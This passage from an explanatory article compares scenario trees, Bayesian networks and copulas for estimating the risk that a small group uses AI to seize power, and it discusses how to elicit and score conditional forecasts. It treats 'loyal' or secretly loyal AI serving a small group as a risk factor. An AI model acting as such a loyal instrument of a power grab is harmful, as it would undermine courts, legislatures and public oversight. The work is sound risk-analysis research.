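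There is little data on AI failures, so Perrier suggests borrowing "lookalike" distributions from similar processes. For example, records of conventional warehouse robots could provide a starting point for AI-driven robots. The analyst adds a small chance of an extreme failure and updates the distribution as real data arrives.

Perrier illustrates this with an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. AI replaces either the picking alone or all three stages. The table shows the average outcome and the expected shortfall (the average over the worst 5% of cases). Lower numbers are better, and the two methods use different scales.

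| Scenario (invented inputs) | Copula: average | Copula: worst 5% | Markov chain: average | Markov chain: worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.97 | 50.45 | 39.57 | 129.83 |
| AI in picking only | 10.86 | 44.82 | 40.36 | 165.64 |
| AI in all stages | 11.83 | 63.09 | 43.94 | 210.77 |

Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average outcome but makes extreme losses worse. In the Markov chain results, however, the average rises each time AI is added. Using AI only for picking reduces extreme losses in the copula model but increases them in the Markov chain. Perrier describes the results as hypothetical, and they mostly reflect the inputs. For instance, the extreme losses come largely from the small chance of drastic failure that the example assumes.

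Some of those inputs are also questionable. The total adds forecast errors, measured in percent, to picking and delivery times. The AI forecaster's rare "extreme" errors average 3.74, but its ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so the extreme errors are usually smaller than the ordinary ones. And the example uses a Gaussian copula, which can't represent failures that stay strongly linked even at the extremes.

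The general approach is more useful than the example because the analyst must state the marginals and the dependence separately, and compare a world with AI to one without it. For power concentration, records of past coups could serve as lookalike data on how often courts, soldiers and the public resist. They would help estimate the marginal probability of F, but they contain no cases in which one group had far better AI than everyone else. They therefore can't show how much exclusive access or loyal AI would change that probability, which is the dependence the copula has to represent.

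### Vine copulas and copula-based networks

A one-parameter Gumbel or Clayton copula links every pair of factors equally strongly. A Gaussian copula can give each pair a different correlation, but the dependence has the same shape for every pair. A vine copula avoids these restrictions by building the joint distribution from two-variable copulas. For X, L and F, the forecaster could choose one copula for the scores of X and L, another for L and F, and a third for X and F once L's score is known. The copula linking exclusive access and loyal AI could then have strong tail dependence while the other two had none.

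Ten factors require 45 such copulas, each with its own shape and strength. To keep this manageable, modellers usually assume that a conditional copula stays the same whatever the value of the variable it is conditional on. For X and F, this means that exclusive access and the failure of outside checks are linked equally strongly whether L's score is low or high. This is doubtful because a group may depend on better AI to defeat the courts only if it lacks a loyal army.

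A copula-based Bayesian network keeps the arrows of an ordinary network but uses a copula instead of a table to link each variable to its parents. The forecaster can change the strength of a link without changing any variable's marginal distribution. A missing arrow still means conditional independence, and if the arrows represent causes, the forecaster can also use the network to study interventions.

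These methods are most useful for continuous quantities, such as the length of a project's lead or the share of an army that AI controls. Seven probabilities fully determine the joint distribution of three yes-or-no events, so a forecaster who can estimate them directly in a tree does not need a copula.

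## How much do the three tools differ on the same inputs?

Exclusive access (X), loyal AI (L) and the failure of outside checks (F) each had an invented marginal probability of 20% in every model, but the tree, the networks and the copula gave different probabilities that all three happen. The table compares these joint probabilities and lists the conditional probabilities behind each result.

| Model (invented inputs) | L given X | F given X and L | All three | At least one |
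|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 20% | 20% | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Common-cause network | 35% | 46% | 3.2% | 42.2% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | 44% | 57% | 5.0% | 38.9% |
| Network without the arrow from X to F | 60% | 50% | 6.0% | 37.0% |
| Full tree | 60% | 60% | 7.2% | 35.2% |
| Upper bound | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

In each row, the probability of all three is 20% multiplied by the two conditional probabilities. The results differ because those conditional probabilities do, and they depend much more on the assumed strength of dependence than on the tool.

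We can check this by giving the tools the same strength of dependence. The common-cause network and the Gaussian copula both gave about 3.2% when each pair of factors coincided 7% of the time. In the full tree, pairs coincide 10.7% of the time on average. To match that, we set each factor's chance in the network to about 65% under rapid progress and 5% otherwise, and the copula's correlation to about 0.66. The network then gives 6.8% and the copula 7.3%, close to the tree's 7.2%.

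The tools still disagree somewhat when they match on how often each pair of factors occurs together, because the probability of all three also depends on how rare the common cause is. For the same pair probabilities, a rare cause with a strong effect makes all three occur together more often than a frequent cause with a milder effect. Suppose pairs still coincide 7% of the time, but rapid progress has a probability of 50% instead of 25%. Each factor then has a 37% chance with rapid progress and a 3% chance without it, and all three occur 2.6% of the time. If rapid progress has a probability of only 5%, the chances become 95% and 16%, and all three occur 4.7% of the time.

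### Strengthening the common cause

The next table shows the common-cause network's results for different chances of each factor under rapid progress. The probability of rapid progress stays at 25%, and the chance of each factor without rapid progress changes to keep each factor's marginal probability at 20%.

| Each factor if progress is rapid (invented) | Each factor otherwise | L given X | All three | At least one |
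|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 40% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 1.8% | 45.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 35% | 3.2% | 42.2% |
| 60% | 6.7% | 46.7% | 5.4% | 37.4% |
| 80% | 0% | 80% | 12.8% | 24.8% |

The probability that all three risk factors happen rises 16-fold from top to bottom, from 0.8% to 12.8%. To get 12.8% by multiplying marginals, a forecaster would have to raise each marginal from 20% to about 50%. The series stops at 80% because at that value the risk factors happen only with rapid progress.

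Even moving from 50% to 60% increases the result by more than two-thirds, and few people could claim to know which figure is better for exclusive access given rapid progress. By comparison, raising every marginal from 20% to 25% under independence only increases the result from 0.8% to 1.6%. Forecasters who debate the marginals and then multiply them may be focusing on the less important question.

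### When one risk factor would be enough

If each factor were enough on its own to cause power concentration, dependence would lower the total risk from 48.8% under independence to 42.2% in the common-cause network and 35.2% in the tree.

F, a weak legislature, fits this reading badly because it doesn't put anybody in power. A more natural case is three groups that each have a 20% chance of seizing control. Assuming independence would then overstate the risk by a factor of at most 1.4 in these examples, whereas it understates the risk by a factor of up to nine when all three factors are necessary.

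### What to work on first

Dependence also affects which policy looks best. If we read the common-cause network causally, preventing rapid progress cuts the probability that all three risk factors occur from 3.2% to 0.1%. Halving the chance of F, whatever the speed of progress, cuts it to 1.6%. If we assumed the factors were independent, halving the chance of F would appear to remove only 0.4 percentage points of risk instead of 1.6, and the model would have no common cause to act on.

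That comparison favours the policy on AI progress because that policy eliminates rapid progress, while the other only halves F. Halving the chance of rapid progress would give 1.65%, almost the same as halving F. The common cause becomes a better target when any two factors are enough for power concentration, as the next table shows. The tree's figures assume that X comes first and that all its links to L and F are causal.

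| Policy (invented inputs) | At least two factors: common-cause network | At least two factors: tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 17.6% |
| Halve the chance of rapid progress | 8.7% | Not in the model |
| Halve the chance of X | 10.8% | 10.6% |
| Halve the chance of L in every situation | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| Halve the chance of F in every situation | 10.8% | 14.8% |

In the tree, exclusive access is the best of the three factors to work on because it makes the other two more likely, but in the network it is no better than the others.

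The phrase "in every situation" also matters. Suppose a reform halves the chance that outside checks fail when progress is slow, but does nothing when it is rapid. The marginal probability of F falls from 20% to 16.25%, but the probability of all three barely changes, from 3.20% to 3.16%. If the reform works only when progress is rapid, the probability of all three falls to 1.64%, so nearly all the benefit comes from courts and legislatures that can cope with rapid change.

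An analyst can't answer these questions with the copula, because it has no variable for rapid progress and doesn't specify whether halving F's probability changes the correlation. Lowering F's marginal to 10% in the copula that matched the network at 3.2%, while keeping the correlation, gives 2.0%, compared with the network's 1.6%. Keeping the correlation assumes that the remaining failures of outside checks are concentrated in futures where X and L are also likely, which may or may not be true of a real reform.

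*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how smaller conflicts could increase risks from AI, gives higher priority to variables that appear in several risk pathways, other things being equal. But the variables may differ greatly in how hard they are to change. For example, slowing AI progress could be much harder than strengthening a court.

### Choosing a tool

| | Scenario tree | Bayesian network | Copula |
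|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers for 3 yes-or-no factors | 7 | 7 with one common cause | 4 with one shared correlation, 6 with one for each pair |
| Numbers for 10 factors | 1,023 | 21 with one common cause | 11 or 55 |
| Readability | Easy to follow as a story, until there are too many branches | Shows the assumed links, but the numbers are in separate tables | Compact, but few readers can interpret a correlation between hidden scores |
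| Updating on news | Remove the branches that the news rules out and rescale the rest | Software updates every variable | Possible to calculate, but without an explanation |
| Causal questions | Only with extra assumptions about why the branches differ | Yes, if the arrows run from cause to effect | No |
| Continuous variables | Divided into ranges | Usually divided into ranges | Handled directly |
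| Typical error | Copying a marginal probability onto every branch | Leaving out an arrow or a common cause | Choosing the wrong shape for rare events |

Dividing quantities into ranges quickly increases the number of probabilities a Bayesian network needs. The number needed for a child's table is the product of its parents' numbers of states, multiplied by one less than the child's number of states (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025, *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*). If X, L and F each had a low, medium and high level, the table for F would need 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 numbers instead of 4.

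Noisy-OR assumes that each parent affects the child separately. Drury and colleagues think this is usually too rigid for complex systems and propose sorting the parents into groups. Parents can interact freely within a group, but each group affects the child separately. With ten yes-or-no parents in five pairs, the modeller would need about 20 numbers instead of 1,024. Exclusive access and loyal AI could share a group, so the model could still let them reinforce each other.

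Networks also have a practical advantage when experts must supply the numbers. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) found little guidance on asking experts about dependence, except for Bayesian networks. It also describes adding explanatory variables that produce the dependence, instead of asking about it directly. Rapid progress is such a variable in the common-cause network.

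Copulas are most suitable when a forecaster has good marginal distributions for continuous quantities and doesn't need to explain the link between them. *Performing Bayesian Risk Aggregation using Discrete Approximation Algorithms with Graph Factorization* (2015), a thesis on adding up financial risks, argues that correlation alone ignores analysts' reasonable beliefs about causes. Data on extreme cases are also scarce. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) considers copulas for failures that hit many users of an AI service at once, and suggests estimating tail dependence from cloud outages and similar incidents because there are too few past losses.

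### Building scenarios before adding numbers

The December 2025 review *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues) recommends using the tools in sequence. Analysts would first map the paths from a hazard to a harm, for example with event trees or fault trees, and then estimate probabilities with methods that allow for dependence, such as Bayesian networks. The scenario comes first because a conditional probability has no clear meaning until analysts specify what happens before the event. Without a scenario, they also tend to quantify whatever is easy to measure, such as an AI system's score on a test, instead of what matters most for the harm.

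The nuclear industry already combines diagrams in this way, using an event tree for the sequence of events in an accident and a fault tree for each safety system involved. For power concentration, an event tree could cover X, L and F in order, and a fault tree for F could show how the courts, legislature, press and rival firms might all fail.

A fault tree is easy to convert to a network. According to *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007), the causes below a gate become parents of the event above it, and conditional probabilities can replace the strict AND or OR rule. The example's AND gate makes power concentration certain when all three factors are present and impossible when only two are. A network could instead give it an 80% chance with all three and a 10% chance with exactly two, though these figures are also invented. With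 the tree's probabilities of 7.2% for all three factors and 10.4% for exactly two, the total risk would be 80% × 7.2% + 10% × 10.4% = 6.8%.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* summarises the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Analysts select representative scenarios, break each into steps, estimate how much AI helps at each step, and simulate the result. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyberattacks and uses AI systems' scores on hacking tests to inform the estimates. When the same score informs several steps, it works like a common cause, because a more capable system makes all those steps easier.

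Touzet and colleagues give a sensible order of work, but haven't shown that it produces more accurate forecasts. The other three papers don't provide independent support, since Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos co-wrote all four. The 22 experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reached no consensus on which kind of model suits which AI risk.

### Precise models of invented inputs

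Several workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile when the evidence is so poor. Extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy, and the result may depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that modelling dependence can introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat its purpose. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones.

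The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, takes a similar objection further. According to Touzet and colleagues, it doesn't certify submarines on the basis of probabilistic risk assessments, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must show by measurement and testing that the hull will hold. That is a good rule for a hull, but nobody can test whether a legislature would resist a coup by a group with the best AI. Even submarine safety engineers sometimes estimate probabilities for new technology, such as the risk of fire from lithium-ion batteries.

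The usual reply to the objection is that leaving out dependence is also an assumption. A forecaster who multiplies three marginals has assumed that P(L|X) and P(F|X and L) are both exactly 20%, and those figures are as invented as the tree's 60%. They are also harder to defend, because there are reasons to expect the risk factors to occur together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current models assume independence, although this is "rarely justified". For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

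If a forecaster has no idea how strongly rapid progress affects the three factors, the sensitivity series gives a range of 0.8% to 12.8%. Assuming independence replaces that range with its lowest value, 0.8%. This single figure implies more precision than the forecaster has, even though the model's simplicity makes it look modest.

Giving ranges for the marginals doesn't solve this problem. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) claims that representing each variable as a probability distribution prevents the false precision of single estimates. Distributions do help with uncertainty about the inputs. But if a forecaster gives each of X, L and F a range of 15% to 25% and multiplies them, the product ranges only from 0.3% to 1.6%, which excludes the result of every dependent model in the first table.

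The objection is more convincing as a case against adding detail than against modeling dependence. Adding ten poorly understood variables to a network may well make it worse, but a common cause takes only one extra variable, and a simple copula needs only one correlation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests comparing several imperfect models, checking which inputs change the answer, and recording the evidence for each assumption so that analysts know what to revise when something changes.

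It also argues that agreement on which policy is better can matter more than agreement on the size of the risk. In the example, when two factors are enough, the tree favours reducing exclusive access over strengthening outside checks, while the common-cause network rates them equally. To resolve this disagreement, the forecaster would need evidence about whether exclusive access itself weakens outside checks or rapid progress causes both, which more precise marginals wouldn't provide.

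## How should forecasters be asked for conditional probabilities?

A scenario tree for exclusive access (X), loyal AI (L) and the failure of outside checks (F) needs seven probabilities, six of them conditional. There are no past cases to count, so an analyst has to get these numbers from people. Elicitation is a structured procedure for doing this. Experiments have given conflicting results on which kind of question works best for judging how events are linked.

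### Five ways to ask about the same link

An analyst might want to know how strongly the leading AI project's lead over its rivals is associated with the share of a country's military that AI controls. The table adapts five kinds of question from the review by Werner and colleagues to this pair of quantities.

| Quantity | Example question | Answer if there is no link |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | If the lead is above its median, how likely is the share to be above its median? | 50% |
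| Joint probability | How likely are both to be in the top 20% of their distributions? | 4% |
| Conditional quantile | If the lead is at its 90th percentile, at what percentile do you expect the share to be? | 50th |
| Same side of the medians | How likely are both to be above their medians or both below? | 50% |
| Correlation | What is the rank correlation between the lead and the share? | 0 |

An analyst can convert one kind of answer into another only by assuming a copula. Suppose a forecaster gives a 67% chance that the lead and the share are on the same side of their medians. The Clayton, Gaussian and Gumbel copulas with a Kendall's τ of 1/3 all fit this answer. But if the lead is in its top 20%, the chance that the share is also in its top 20% is 33% with the Clayton copula, 44% with the Gaussian and 51% with the Gumbel. An analyst who needs this probability should therefore ask forecasters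 for it directly.

A small error in a joint probability can produce a larger error in the conditional probability derived from it. If two events each have a 20% probability, an error of one percentage point in their joint probability changes the implied conditional probability by five points. Werner and colleagues say that people also tend to overestimate the chance that several events all happen.

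Conditional quantiles are difficult to elicit accurately because people expect the two variables to match too closely. If the rank correlation is 0.5 and the percentiles are linearly related, a lead at the 90th percentile implies an expected share at only the 70th. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, give a similar example in which men's weight and height have an assumed correlation of 0.5. The best prediction for a man whose weight is one standard deviation above average is a height half a standard deviation above average, but people usually predict a height closer to one full standard deviation above.

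Asking forecasters to compare two cases avoids percentiles. *Elicitation of Rank Correlations with Probabilities of Concordance* (Ramousse, Mendoza-Lugo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two randomly chosen Dutch men. How likely is the taller man to be the heavier one too? An answer of 50% means no link between height and weight, and 100% means a perfect one. This probability of concordance, P꜀, can be converted to Kendall's τ using τ = 2P꜀ − 1. The question is harder to picture for AI transitions because there is no population of them from which to draw two. Ramousse and colleagues also accept that the method may be unsuitable for rare events.

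### What the experiments found

The best-known comparison is Clemen, Fischer and Winkler's *Assessing dependence* (2000), which tested six methods of eliciting dependence in two experiments. People were most accurate when they simply stated a correlation, and they found this easier than the alternatives. The participants were MBA students with some statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight, or a share price and a stock index. According to Werner and colleagues, conditional probabilities came fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied impossible correlations.

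A later experiment in Delft gave a less clear result. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, recruited nine graduate students and five researchers and gave them two datasets on sulphur dioxide from power plants and fine particles in Alabama's air. They kept the real links between the variables in one dataset, but in the other they changed the strength of the links and made one negative.

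Each participant answered conditional questions about one dataset and correlation questions about the other. For the conditional questions, participants considered the samples in which emissions from certain plants were at or above their median, and estimated in how many of those the particles were also at or above theirs. For the correlation questions, participants stated one correlation and then gave the ratios of the others to it. The table shows the average error in the correlations that the researchers derived from the answers.

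| Dataset | Conditional questions | Correlations and ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Real links | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Altered links | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Stating correlations was clearly better only for the real data, perhaps because those links made physical sense. When the researchers compared each participant's whole set of correlations with the true set, they found no significant difference between the methods. Errors tended to grow with the number of conditions, which went up to five, but the trend was statistically significant in only one of the four groups.

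Participants who were good at judging single quantities weren't necessarily good at judging correlations between quantities. In one group, the person with by far the best-calibrated ranges for single quantities gave some of the least accurate sets of correlations. An analyst therefore can't choose people for conditional questions based only on their record on ordinary forecasts.

Ramousse and colleagues asked five experts ten concordance questions about the ageing of building ventilation systems, in a case study that did not compare methods. Each answer limited the range of the later ones, because some sets of correlations are impossible. For example, if one variable has a correlation of 0.5 with a second and 0.7 with a third, the correlation between the second and third must be between −0.27 and 0.97. Three experts had to revise their answers several times to stay within these limits. One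 of them complained that the limits kept him from expressing his experience in numbers, and two found the questions vague.

Other studies conflict more directly with the findings of Clemen and colleagues. Werner and colleagues cite several authors who consider directly stated correlations unreliable, and a study that concluded that even trained statisticians have trouble judging correlations from scatterplots. They also describe an experiment by Revie, Bedford and Walls in which the most accurate method was to fix the value of one quantity and ask for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the other. Differences between participants may explain part of the disagreement, since Werner and colleagues attribute the good results for stated correlations mainly to the participants' statistical skill.

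Using more than one method is a reasonable response to this conflict. Clemen and colleagues found that averaging one person's answers from several methods can improve accuracy. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that adding methods and adding experts both help, with diminishing returns. Suppose L and X each have a probability of 20%, and a forecaster puts P(L|X) at 60%, which implies a joint probability of 12%, but separately puts the joint probability at 8%. Averaging the two joint probabilities gives 10%, which corresponds to a P(L|X) of 50%.

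None of these experiments closely resembles the problem of AI power concentration. The participants judged quantities that they had seen vary or had data on, and a correlation summarises that kind of experience. Nobody has seen exclusive access vary along with loyal AI. X, L and F are also yes-or-no events, so they have no medians to ask about, and the tree needs conditional probabilities anyway. For this example, it makes sense to ask for those probabilities directly and use another format as a check.

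### A protocol for X, L and F

The steps below are mostly standard in expert elicitation, with details adapted to the example. The 2018 chapter by Werner and colleagues adds a trial run and some training, which would come between steps 3 and 4, after the questions are ready but before forecasters give reasons or numbers.

1. Define each event so that a stranger could later decide whether it happened. X could mean that a named panel of evaluators judges one organisation's AI to be at least 12 months ahead of everyone else's, and that at most 20 people control its use (both thresholds are invented). L needs rewording, because "AI loyal to that group" has no meaning if no group gained exclusive access. "AI loyal to a small group" works on every branch. F is about what would happen if somebody attempted a power grab, so unless somebody does, only a panel's judgement can settle it.

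2. Fix the dates. If X and L both have the same deadline, one forecaster may imagine exclusive access coming first and another may imagine it coming last. The questions below therefore ask about X at the end of 2032 and about L and F at the end of 2035. Secret loyalty might come to light only years later, so the definition of L also needs a date by which an investigation must have found it.

3. Choose the order of conditioning. Chronological order is usually easiest, because people prefer to reason from causes to effects.

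4. Collect reasons before numbers. Forecasters should describe how the condition could come about, what else would then be true, and how the next event could fail to happen.

5. Ask for the probability both if the condition holds and if it fails. Counts can make this easier: "Of 100 futures with exclusive access, how many have loyal AI?"

6. Calculate what the answers imply and show it to the forecaster. This includes the marginal probabilities and the chance that all three events happen.

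7. Allow revision, but keep the original answers and record the reason for each change.

For three events, steps 3 and 5 lead to seven questions, each answered with a probability. The answers shown are the invented inputs of the full tree. The last column gives the chance that the condition holds, which would let someone eventually score the answer.

| | Question | Invented answer | Chance the condition holds |
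|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will a small group have exclusive access to the strongest AI at the end of 2032? | 20% | No condition |
| 2 | If so, will AI loyal to a small group run much of the military and government at the end of 2035? | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | If no group has exclusive access at the end of 2032, will such loyal AI be in place at the end of 2035? | 10% | 80% |
| 4 | If there is both exclusive access and loyal AI, would outside checks fail to stop a power grab at the end of 2035? | 60% | 12% |
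| 5 | If there is exclusive access but no loyal AI, would they fail? | 35% | 8% |
| 6 | If there is loyal AI but no exclusive access, would they fail? | 35% | 8% |
| 7 | If there is neither, would they fail? | 10% | 72% |

Any seven answers between 0% and 100% give a coherent joint distribution. This is a practical advantage over asking for correlations, where Ramousse and colleagues had to ask experts to change answers that were mathematically impossible. The answers can be incoherent only if the analyst also asks for another quantity, such as the marginal probability of L.

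Asking for more estimates is still worthwhile, because a contradiction can show that a forecaster hasn't thought something through. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, gives an example in which an expert puts an event at 10%, then estimates how likely a related development is and how likely the event is with and without it. The later estimates imply a 13% chance of the event. Molly treats the gap as information, since a condition that changes somebody's mind is probably important.

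A second format can work in the same way. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* first asked experts to judge the link between pupils' cognitive potential and their performance at school. It then asked how often, out of a hundred random pairs of pupils, the one with more potential would also perform better. It didn't explain how this number relates to a correlation, so that experts couldn't repeat their first answer. For X and L, the analyst could ask for P(X|L) on a separate page and compare the two joint probabilities.

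Seven questions are manageable, but a model with many factors would need far too many, so an analyst has to choose which conditions to ask about. Molly ranks possible conditions by mutual information, a measure that the Forecasting Research Institute also uses. For each combination of two events happening or not, we divide its probability by what it would be under independence, take the logarithm, and multiply by the combination's probability. The sum over the four combinations is zero if the events are independent, and grows as one tells us more about the other. In the tree, X and L have a mutual information of about 0.15 bits, and X and F about 0.09. (Molly's published code uses base-10 logarithms but labels the results as bits, which changes the scale but not the ranking.)

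At a small forecasting event in 2023, Molly and Rajashree Agrawal also had participants judge possible conditions without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated conditions from a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-3.5 as more informative than those from people. This is evidence that language models can suggest useful conditions, but not that their conditional probabilities are coherent. An analyst could test coherence by asking a model for each of the seven answers and each marginal in a separate session, so that no answer depends on an earlier one, and then applying the checks below.

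### Two checks on the answers

The first check compares a marginal probability with the joint probability from one branch. If the probability of exclusive access, P(X), is 20% and P(L|X) is 60%, the probability of both X and L is 12%, so P(L) must be at least 12%. A forecaster who puts P(L) at 10% has contradicted themselves, whatever probability they give L without exclusive access.

The second check uses both branches. The two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each condition is, must average to the marginal:

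P(L) = P(X) × P(L|X) + P(not X) × P(L|not X)

With the tree's figures, this is 20% × 60% + 80% × 10% = 20%. Suppose a forecaster instead answers 20% to question 3 but also gives L a marginal probability of 20%. Their conditional answers imply a marginal of 28%. They could raise the marginal to 28%, lower the answer to question 3 to 10%, or decide that exclusive access makes no difference to L. The analyst shouldn't choose for them, because the first two changes leave the joint probability of X and L at 12%, while the last reduces it to 4%.

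The same check works for F, with four branches instead of two, but it isn't very sensitive to the answer that matters most. If the answer to question 4 falls from 60% to 40%, the marginal probability of F falls only from 20% to 17.6%, which few people would notice. But the chance that all three events happen falls by a third, from 7.2% to 4.8%. If the answer to question 7 rises from 10% to 15% instead, the marginal rises to 23.6% and the chance of all three stays the same. So forecasters should also see the joint probability, preferably in a form like "about 1 in 14".

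Showing forecasters all the combinations at once can also help. Werner and colleagues report that Moskowitz and Sarin saw large improvements in conditional judgements after giving people a table of joint probabilities. For X and L, such a table has four cells: both happen in 12% of futures, only X in 8%, only L in 8%, and neither in 72%. A forecaster who thinks loyal AI would almost never appear without exclusive access can see that the 8% for "only L" is too high.

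Passing both checks doesn't make an answer accurate. Somebody who writes 20% for all seven questions is perfectly coherent and has assumed full independence.

### From conditional probabilities to correlations

In a Gaussian copula, P(L|X) determines the correlation between the hidden scores of X and L. With both marginals at 20%, software finds the correlation ρ that makes the probability of both scores exceeding 0.84 equal to 20% × P(L|X). The last column gives the probability that a forecaster with the same beliefs should state when asked how likely the two hidden scores are to fall on the same side of their medians.

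| P(L\|X) | P(L\|not X) | Correlation ρ | Both scores on the same side of their medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 50% |
| 35% | 16.25% | 0.34 | 61% |
| 44% | 14% | 0.5 | 67% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.75 | 77% |

An answer below 20% gives a negative correlation, with 10% corresponding to about −0.28. The conversion also depends on the marginals. If each event has a probability of 5%, a conditional probability of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88 instead of 0.75. So an analyst who revises the marginals has to decide whether the forecaster's belief was about the conditional probability or the correlation.

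Clemen and Reilly (1999) note that the copula approach works only if experts can judge correlations reliably. Asking forecasters for a conditional probability and converting it to a correlation avoids asking them for an unfamiliar statistic. But the pairwise correlations also determine P(F|X and L), so the copula's value replaces the forecaster's own answer to question 4. If the two values differ a lot, the copula is probably the wrong model.

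Some people are more comfortable with words than with numbers. For human errors in nuclear plants, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction converts a verbal judgement of how strongly two errors depend on each other into a conditional probability. Werner and colleagues give its formula:

P(B|A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1)

K is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium and 1 for high. If P(B) is 20%, the corresponding conditional probabilities are 24%, 31% and 60%, so the invented P(L|X) in the tree would count as high dependence. The scale was made for operators' mistakes, and there is no reason why "medium" should mean the same for coups.

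### Errors in conditional judgement

The most familiar error is to confuse P(A|B) with P(B|A). David Eddy reported in a 1982 study that doctors had mistaken the chance of a positive X-ray given cancer for the chance of cancer given a positive X-ray. The confusion is harmless in the example because X and L have the same marginal probability, which makes P(L|X) and P(X|L) equal. Suppose instead that X has a probability of 20%, L has a probability of only 5%, and X is present in 80% of the futures with L. X and L then happen together 4% of the time, so P(L|X) is 20%. A forecaster who answered 80% would imply a joint probability of 16%, more than three times the probability of L, and the first check would reveal the mistake.

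People can also confuse a conditional probability with a joint one. Werner and colleagues explain in a 2018 chapter that some people read "A and B" as "A and then B" and give the probability of B once A has happened. In the tree, a forecaster who did this would answer 60% when the joint probability is 12%. The question should make clear whether A has already happened or is still uncertain.

Causal stories can distort judgements too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to compare the probability that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does with the probability that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The correct answer was that the two are equal, which 75 people chose, but 69 thought the first was higher and only 21 thought the second was. Tversky and Kahneman caution that the wording may explain part of this result.

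A forecaster who has just read a vivid story in which exclusive access leads to loyal AI may put P(L|X) too high for the same reason. People also give too much weight to cases where both factors are present and too little to other cases. Asking forecasters about futures without exclusive access helps with this, as does asking how else loyal AI could appear. The chapter also recommends using experts with different backgrounds.

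These errors vary in direction. In other experiments, people revised their probabilities too little when they received new information. When judging somebody's sex from their height, for instance, participants underestimated how many tall people are men. Adjusting every conditional probability by a standard amount would therefore be a mistake.

For AI, treating a condition as an intervention is probably a more serious error. A forecaster asked for P(F|X) may imagine today's world with only one change, that a group has exclusive access. In the common-cause network, this gives 20% instead of the correct 35%, because it ignores the evidence that exclusive access provides about the speed of progress. "Suppose you learn that a group has gained exclusive access" is better wording than "Suppose a group were given exclusive access", which describes an intervention.

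This matters more if the condition is unlikely, because something unusual must have caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rapid progress has only a 5% chance, and that X has a 50% chance with it and a 1% chance without it. X then has about a 3.5% chance, but if it happens, the probability of rapid progress rises to 72%. If F has a 50% chance with rapid progress and a 10% chance without it, X raises the probability of F from 12% to 39%. A forecaster who thinks X is far-fetched may not bother to imagine such a world in detail. A simple remedy is to ask "What would have to be true for this to happen?" before asking for a number.

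### Scoring forecasts whose condition never occurs

The usual rule is to score a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs, and otherwise to cancel it. This doesn't give forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose somebody believes that P(L|X) is 60%, and the analyst uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), where lower is better. If X happens and the forecast was q, the expected score is 0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q², which is lowest when q is 60%. Futures without X add nothing, so they don't change the best answer. (A forecaster who can influence whether X happens may still have a reason to misreport.)

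Cancelling does weaken the reward for careful thought. A careless answer of 20% would worsen this forecaster's expected score by 0.16 if X happens. But X has only a 20% chance of happening, so the average penalty is 0.032. The average penalty for the same mistake on question 4 is even smaller, because its condition holds in only 12% of futures.

Asking about both the presence and the absence of each condition also lets the analyst score exactly three of the seven questions whatever happens: question 1, one of the two about L, and one of the four about F. If each score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the three scores add up to the logarithm of the forecaster's probability for the whole scenario. A forecaster's score therefore depends on their joint distribution even if X never occurs.

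For example, the tree's answers give a probability of 80% × 90% × 90% = 64.8% that none of the three events happens, compared with 51.2% under independence. If none happens, the forecaster who expected dependence gets the better score, but this is weak evidence for dependence, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 to 1. If all three events happened, the ratio would be 9 to 1.

An analyst can't tell who is good at conditional forecasting from one scenario that resolves in 2035. The analyst also needs questions whose answers are already known or will be known early, which specialists in elicitation call seed questions. These should be conditional, since the Delft experiment found that skill at estimating single quantities didn't carry over to estimating the links between them. They should also be on a related subject. Ramousse and colleagues had no suitable data on ventilation, so they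 tested their experts on rainfall at three Dutch weather stations. Two experts scored at least 0.85 out of 1 and the other three scored less than 0.66, but the researchers admitted that the test measured familiarity with probability rather than knowledge of ventilation.

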